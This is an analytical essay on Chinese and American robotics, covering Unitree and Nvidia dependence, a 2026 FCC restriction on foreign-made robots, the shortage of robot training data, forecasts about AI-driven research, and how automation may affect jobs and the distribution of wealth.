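Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has long considered AI harder than hardware. In an April 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, he said that language models don't suit robots because they learn from text, and that nobody had yet built a true large model for robotics. He described the hardware as "just a few joints". He predicted that some company would have a fairly general robot model by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take three to five years. He hoped the company would be Unitree but thought an American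 one was more likely.

His shorter forecast looks too optimistic. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer wrote in November 2025 that neither China nor the West had achieved fully autonomous embodied AI, and MERICS found in 2026 that Chinese teams still lacked general models. His longer forecast runs to 2029, so it could still prove right. The head of the most successful hardware company in the field considered hardware the easy part and expected Americans to solve the rest first.

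Chinese robot makers also depend on an American company, Nvidia, at several stages. Developers usually train a robot in simulation first, where it can fall thousands of times without breaking. Unitree uses Nvidia's Isaac Lab software for this, and Galbot used Nvidia's simulator to produce a dataset of hand grasps. In the finished robot, an Nvidia Jetson module processes sensor data and runs the model that controls movement. Unitree, UBTech, AgiBot, Galbot and EngineAI were among the first companies to receive the latest version, Jetson Thor.

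Having to buy chips doesn't hold a company back while it can buy the best ones, but the US government could stop the sales. American export controls have focused on chips for training large models in data centres, and Nvidia's Jetson modules are poorly suited to that. MERICS thinks this could change as the modules become more powerful. Chinese chipmakers are developing alternatives, but switching to them would also mean rebuilding software written for Nvidia's tools.

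China also depends on foreign suppliers for some mechanical parts. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. An industry ranking cited by MERICS gives Japan an A for key components, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C, but it gives American companies an A for computing and data processing. American robot makers therefore depend on China in turn, and a new American rule has made that dependence much more awkward.

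### The American restriction on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC (2026) acted on a finding by national security agencies that hostile parties could spy on Americans through networked robots or take control of the robots remotely, and that relying on foreign robots made American supply chains vulnerable.

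The rule covers ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, sense their surroundings, connect to a network and can operate at a distance from a person. This includes humanoids, robot dogs, self-driving warehouse vehicles and robot vacuum cleaners. It excludes drones and connected cars, which have their own rules, and robot arms fixed to a factory floor, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. It applies to every foreign country and to American companies that manufacture abroad. To avoid it, a company must generally build the robot in the United States with domestic parts making up more than 65% of the cost, or get an exemption from the Department of War.

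Models that already had approval can stay on sale. A contributor to the robotics forum thread *Chinese legged/humanoids banned in USA, what are the alternatives?* says these include Unitree's G1, R1 and H2. The R1 and H2 were approved in June, weeks before the cutoff. But Morrison Foerster warns that even minor changes to an approved model may need new approval, which the FCC could refuse. The rule therefore limits the benefit of the Chinese makers' greatest strength, the speed at which they redesign their robots, because they may be unable to sell the newer versions in the US.

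In *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026), the research firm IDC models the effects of the restriction lasting until 2030. In its worst case, American humanoid sales fall 41% below IDC's earlier forecast in 2027 and 58% below it in 2030, while robot vacuum cleaner sales end up only 18% below. American humanoid makers can't fill the gap because they rely on Chinese motors, actuators, batteries and rare earths, and IDC doesn't expect them to reach mass production before the end of 2028. Chinese makers send more robots to Europe instead, and demand inside China barely changes. The American humanoid market is very small, so even these large percentage falls involve few robots.

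The US ban on new Chinese robots affects researchers first. RoboStore, Unitree's main North American distributor, had sold Unitree robots to Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia. Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) reports that RoboStore now plans to build its own robots on Long Island. American robot companies had lobbied for action against cheap Chinese humanoids, but Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms* points out that many of these companies use Chinese parts or assemble abroad, so the ban may also block their own new models.

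Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* defends the timing on the grounds that acting now is much cheaper than replacing millions of foreign robots later, and that American suppliers need certainty before they invest. That is sensible if the security risk is as serious as the agencies think. Humanoids in the United States are used almost entirely for research and entertainment, so few businesses would have to give up a machine they depend on. But American companies would learn to make better humanoids through that research, and expensive robots will slow it down.

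A few months before the rule, Taylor Ogan complained in the Shenzhen episode of Hsu's podcast that Americans are denied the best Chinese products. Hsu was sympathetic, but the complaint was mostly Ogan's. The FCC's rule has since made the complaint true of future Chinese humanoids. For now, Americans stand to lose a cheap laboratory machine that matters a lot to robotics departments and hardly at all to anyone else. The restriction doesn't cover fixed industrial arms, so it doesn't stop American factories from buying the kind of robot in which China's lead is clearest.

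### What the sceptics leave standing

LatePost's findings are about embodied AI start-ups, and they do little to weaken the case for China's industrial robots. According to MERICS, China produced 556,000 industrial robots and 12,800 humanoids in 2025, or about 43 industrial robots for every humanoid. The two million industrial robots already at work in Chinese factories do fixed tasks, so they don't need a general robot model to be worth their price.

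Ding's broader argument about diffusion is partly persuasive even here. China's robot density is low, as one would expect if the best factories had automated heavily and the rest had not. But it is rising much faster than North America's, so "slow diffusion" describes the trend poorly.

Rui offers the best reply on humanoids, while conceding most of the objection. After the April visits, Rui was less convinced that household robots were close but more convinced that China had an advantage in the system around them. Suppliers, factories, investors, local governments and customers are all involved in the same experiment, and they learn something about what customers want and what breaks from each robot they put to use. Rui sells access to this industry and can't repeat much of what companies said in confidence, which is a reason for some skepticism about the optimism. But Rui also reports the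 waste, the hype and the circular funding, which makes the favourable part easier to believe.

The most useful product of this system may be a factory arm that can pick up many different objects, rather than a humanoid. Manufacturers told Rui that ordinary industrial robots are too inflexible for short production runs and changing orders, so people still do much of that work. Several Chinese companies now specialise in robotic hands, most of which go onto factory arms. An arm that could handle more kinds of objects would be valuable even if it stayed in one place, and China already has the factories and engineers to use it. This is a more convincing route from China's existing lead to useful embodied AI than dancing humanoids are.

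Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer point out that Chinese provinces also competed wastefully over electric cars, and that the competition still helped produce a world-leading industry. So it would be unwise to dismiss robot companies just because some are overvalued. But the comparison can't show that a particular technology will work, and the robots LatePost's reporters looked at didn't work.

Hsu was talking about industrial automation when he said "way ahead of us." Extending the claim to humanoids requires arguing that they will become good enough for customers to buy without a subsidy or a stake in the maker, and that the companies making the most robots will also get the AI that makes them useful. Hsu hasn't made that argument in the conversations where he mentions robots. He did tell Kyle Chan that China was advancing very fast in humanoid robotics, but a robot can improve very fast and still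 be too slow to be useful, for example if it takes 70 seconds to pick up a bearing.

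## Whether better AI will close the gap, and what automation will do to work

In January 2026, Hsu said American spending on data centres, Nvidia chips and model training was close to 2% of GDP. He told Dan Wang that he didn't expect these investments to close the gap with China in automation, "at least for a while", and he called the hope that they would "magical thinking". His claim is more modest than it sounds, because he said only that AI wouldn't necessarily close the gap automatically, and "a while" could mean two years or twenty.

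He was more specific about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than human engineers can follow. In January he guessed it was five or ten years away. When he recorded *State of AI, Summer 2026*, he thought "really significant" activity of this kind was possible within a year or two. The forecasts describe slightly different events, since AI could do a lot of work on its successors while engineers could still follow it, but he clearly expects recursive self-improvement sooner than he did in January.

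Both dates concern AI research, and Hsu doesn't seem to have given one for robots. The closest estimate is from Zihan Wang, at the end of their May 2025 conversation. Wang thought robots could become part of people's lives "within several years" if researchers solved the hardest problem in the field, which is getting robots to generalise from one task to another.

### The case that AI will close the gap

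People who expect AI to close the gap usually think robots are held back mainly by their software. Kynge (2026), in *Is China's humanoid robot industry a bubble?*, argues that fears of weak demand will persist until humanoids reach their "ChatGPT moment". Ryan Julian, a former DeepMind roboticist, told ChinaTalk that making better bodies is "fundamentally an engineering problem", which companies can solve through the usual scaling and cost reduction. He thinks the missing part is a general robot brain. If he is right, American robot companies have been working on the right problem, since he said they mostly see their value in the intelligence, while Chinese companies tend to judge success by the number of robots they produce.

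An American company with good enough AI could also buy the robot hardware. The FCC's restriction on new foreign robots exempts arms fixed to a factory floor, and Japanese and European companies sell those too. Julian estimates that half or more of the labour in a car plant goes into moving parts around, partly because customers want customised cars and each one needs a different set of parts. Welding arms can't do that work, so adding more of them would help little. A robot that could do it would be worth more in an American plant than in a Chinese one, because American wages are higher.

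The most ambitious version of the case relies on AI that does research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, explains why he now expects this sooner. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks next year is plausible. Those fields include the design of motors, gearboxes and production lines. A country that could run millions of AI engineers on its servers might need fewer human engineers in Shenzhen.

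Patel's main evidence is AI's progress in "verifiable domains", where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times and learn from each failure. Hsu similarly says that proposing a better neural network design is much like research in mathematics or physics, which is one reason he follows AI's results in those subjects so closely. But when a robot learns to fold a shirt, each attempt takes as long as the folding does, and somebody has to unfold the shirt afterwards. Progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI will soon speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence about robots.

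In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), even Patel says that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He says he has argued this for a year and a half, and he thinks it is "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. A factory robot would need those learning abilities even more, because it would have to learn how one particular plant operates.

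Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by 2027. That would be a large improvement on the Chinese robot that spent 15 minutes on a towel and didn't finish. The 13 years between Erdil's two dates are consistent with Hsu's "while".

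### The shortage of robot data

An experiment that Julian worked on shows fairly precisely what better AI gives a robot. He and his collaborators took a model that had already learned from images and text, then trained it on recordings of a robot picking things up and putting them down. When they asked the robot to put a toy dinosaur on the German flag, it did. The recordings contained neither a dinosaur nor a German flag, but the model had learned what both looked like from the images and text. It learned how to grip a small object from the robot recordings, and a better language model wouldn't have supplied that skill.

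That second kind of knowledge is very scarce. Julian said that leading AI models train on billions of pairs of images and text, while the robot models with the most data had tens of thousands of examples. In a February 2026 discussion at the Hoover Institution, the Stanford engineer Allison Okamura described a "100,000-year data gap" in robot manipulation. Taken literally, that gap would take 10,000 robots recording day and night ten years to fill, or a million robots about five weeks.

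Julian stresses that diversity of data matters much more than quantity. A model needs a few examples each of a great many tasks, which is the most expensive kind of data to collect. China's ability to build a million robots sooner than anyone else may therefore be less of an advantage than it seems.

A shortage of robots may not be what limits data collection. *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Smart Enough to Take Your Job* (Chen, Baptista and Park, 2026) describes a training centre in southern China with more than 100 humanoids and a dozen trainers in headsets guiding some of them. If each trainer guides one robot, the centre has more robots than it can use, and nearly nine in ten are recording nothing.

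A fair test of progress would be how often a robot succeeds at a task it hasn't practised, in a room it hasn't seen, without a person helping. Videos of single successes are poor evidence of this because viewers don't see the failed attempts. The trainers are at least indirect evidence that robot models don't yet generalise well, since a company whose model did wouldn't need to pay so many people to demonstrate each task.

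Simulation could reduce the need for demonstrations. Julian says that developers can do 99% of the training for walking and dancing on a computer, because the physics is manageable, but that pouring tea or assembling parts is much harder to simulate. Li, Li and Casado (2026) discuss a possible solution, which is to copy real scenes into a simulator, train the robot there and then return it to the real world. Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, bought the simulation start-up SceniX in July to work on this. She has an obvious interest in the method succeeding, but she is right that robots may need a different kind of training from language models.

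Hsu said in the summer that today's neural networks are probably nowhere near the best possible design, and that a better one might be ten or a hundred times more efficient for the same computing budget. This may be the best reason to doubt his January scepticism. He expects AI to help find a better design by proposing changes, testing them on small models and keeping those that work. He was talking about language models and drew no conclusion about robots. But if a new design let robots learn from a hundredth of the data, Okamura's 100,000 years would shrink to 1,000, which 10,000 robots could record in about five weeks. Nobody knows whether such a design exists, but if it does, a few good researchers or AI systems could matter more than all the training centres in China.

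### Parts, factories and physical trials

Suppose a company wants to stop a humanoid's hip from overheating. AI could read the test results, propose a new motor, simulate the heat and rewrite the control software in an afternoon. Somebody would still have to wind the motor, cut the gears, fit them and run the robot until something fails. Testing a joint for 1,000 hours takes six weeks, and better design doesn't change that. Running more robots at once gives the company more results, but each joint still needs the full six weeks to show 1,000 hours of wear.

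Faster design can even increase the advantage of having suppliers nearby. Suppose an American team and a Chinese team each take four weeks to design a new part, but the Americans then wait four weeks to receive and test it while the Chinese wait one. Each version takes the Americans eight weeks and the Chinese five, so the Chinese team is 1.6 times as fast. If AI cuts the design time to almost nothing, the totals fall to about four weeks and one week, and the Chinese team becomes about four times as fast. These numbers are invented, but the story of GoPro and DJI suggests that the difference in waiting time can be at least this large.

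The example assumes that both teams have similar AI. Greeven (2026) argues in *‘China shock 3.0’ is coming. And it’ll be AI-powered robots* that China has the leading open-source models as well as the factories. Hsu said in the summer that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was close to the best American models at writing software and much cheaper to run. Julian thinks Western pessimism about robots comes from this possibility. If intelligence becomes almost free, the country that makes the best bodies at the lowest cost has a huge advantage. But an American company could keep its robot model secret, and even a lead of a year or two might be worth a lot if AI improves as fast as Patel expects.

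AI could also help the United States build factories, for example by planning production lines, finding suppliers and guiding inexperienced workers. The analysts Niko Ciminelli and Reyk Knuhtsen told ChinaTalk that "you can't AI your way out of a hardware problem". That is too strong if it means AI is no help, but it's a fair warning about timing, because somebody still has to order the machines, wait for them and get them running.

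China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025. American factories would have to double their installations every year for more than three years to reach China's 2025 level, and American installations grew 12% in 2025. So Hsu is probably right that AI won't close this gap for a while, even if it advances much faster than he expected in January. American companies could catch up much sooner in what each robot can do.

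### Help or replacement

Julian thinks robots will mostly help workers rather than replace them. He says most new technologies have done so, with "very few instances of pure labor replacement", and that robots capable of taking over whole jobs are still very far off. His timetable, counted from when he spoke, starts with three to five years of trials in which robots move, sort and box things. More delicate factory work, such as assembling parts and fitting wiring, might come in seven to ten years if research goes well. He puts practical home robots more than ten years away because they have to be cheap, versatile and very safe all at once.

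Hsu also points out that a self-driving car that needs a driver half the time isn't much use as a taxi, but a warehouse robot that does half the work can be very useful. The robot could pay for itself long before it was fully autonomous.

But robots that "help" workers without fully replacing any one of them can still reduce the number of jobs. If robots do half the work in a warehouse with 100 employees, the owner needs only 50 people for the same output. The other 50 keep their jobs only if the warehouse handles twice as much. Demand might grow that much, since cheaper services attract more customers. Julian also notes that employers already struggle to fill many of these jobs. He worries that talk of replacement will hold back the West and his own field, which gives him a reason to prefer to say that robots help.

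Taylor Ogan made the same argument to Hsu about office work in *Shenzhen is the Technology Capital of the World, with Taylor Ogan*. An employee who used to spend a week on one presentation can now make seven, and Ogan said a Chinese boss would ask for all seven, while an American boss would be more likely to dismiss the employee. This works as long as there is demand for the extra presentations.

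### Who would keep the gains

In that conversation, Hsu himself was concerned with who gets the money. He had recently tried out an argument on start-up founders at Network School, a community on an island near Singapore, and thought it had surprised them. He argued that as OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, a fairly small group of owners could capture a growing part of society's wealth. He said rich oligarchs "basically control the government" in the United States, so the government would let them keep the money. China might develop equally good AI, but he expected its government to force some distribution of the wealth, so an 18-year-old who couldn't find a job might still benefit. He concluded that "maybe" people who care about human thriving "should be rooting for a socialist government to actually win the AI race".

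He presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. It would require a Chinese government both able and willing to redistribute. Its ability isn't much in doubt. In 2021, during a crackdown on technology companies, Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan to Xi Jinping's "common prosperity" campaign.

There is less sign that China is willing to redistribute income. According to its finance ministry, personal income tax raised only about 8% of the country's tax revenue in 2024, while value-added tax raised 38%. Value-added tax usually falls more heavily on the poor because they spend more of what they earn. In the United States, individual income tax raises about half of federal revenue. Xi also warned in 2021 against "welfarism" that rewards laziness. Dan Wang had expressed a similar doubt to Hsu in January. He asked "what sort of socialism is this?" and said that China has no real unions and arrests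 Marxist organisers.

China has faced mass displacement before. According to a 2004 government white paper, state-owned companies laid off about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003. The government gave many of them allowances and help finding work, but it let the layoffs happen because it wanted more efficient companies. It may want the same now, since PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) reports that state policies are supporting the spread of AI through the job market. It also reports that some economists think these policies could weaken the economy.

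Ogan told Hsu that it is "very, very difficult" to fire people in China and that most of them stay with one company for life. He is right that Chinese workers have more legal protection than Americans, whose employers can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. Under China's Labour Contract Law, an employer needs a legal ground and generally owes a month's pay for each year of service. But for many workers, this severance isn't expensive. A worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and has been there for five years would be entitled to roughly 33,000 yuan. If a robot could do the job, the severance would delay the employer's return on the robot by about five months.

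The law also doesn't protect people who are never hired, including Hsu's 18-year-old. Ogan said he saw no sign in China of the fear that young Americans feel about AI, which is hard to reconcile with the worries PBS News found there a few months later. The people he meets in Shenzhen's technology companies are probably among those with the least reason to worry.

Even a generous Chinese government would have little reason to support people in Brazil or Ohio. Hsu extends his argument from Chinese citizens to all of humanity without explaining how the benefits would reach people in other countries. The most likely way is through cheap exports, which don't require socialism.

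Hsu's remarks on competition suggest a better reason for hope. In the summer he said that American models might cost five or ten times as much per token (the small unit of text by which companies charge for AI) as Chinese ones. He thought this competition might leave OpenAI worth $300 billion instead of the trillion dollars investors expected to pay. Owners who can't charge high prices can't keep most of the gains, whatever their government lets them do. Customers everywhere would keep more of the money, but only if neither country's companies won the race outright.
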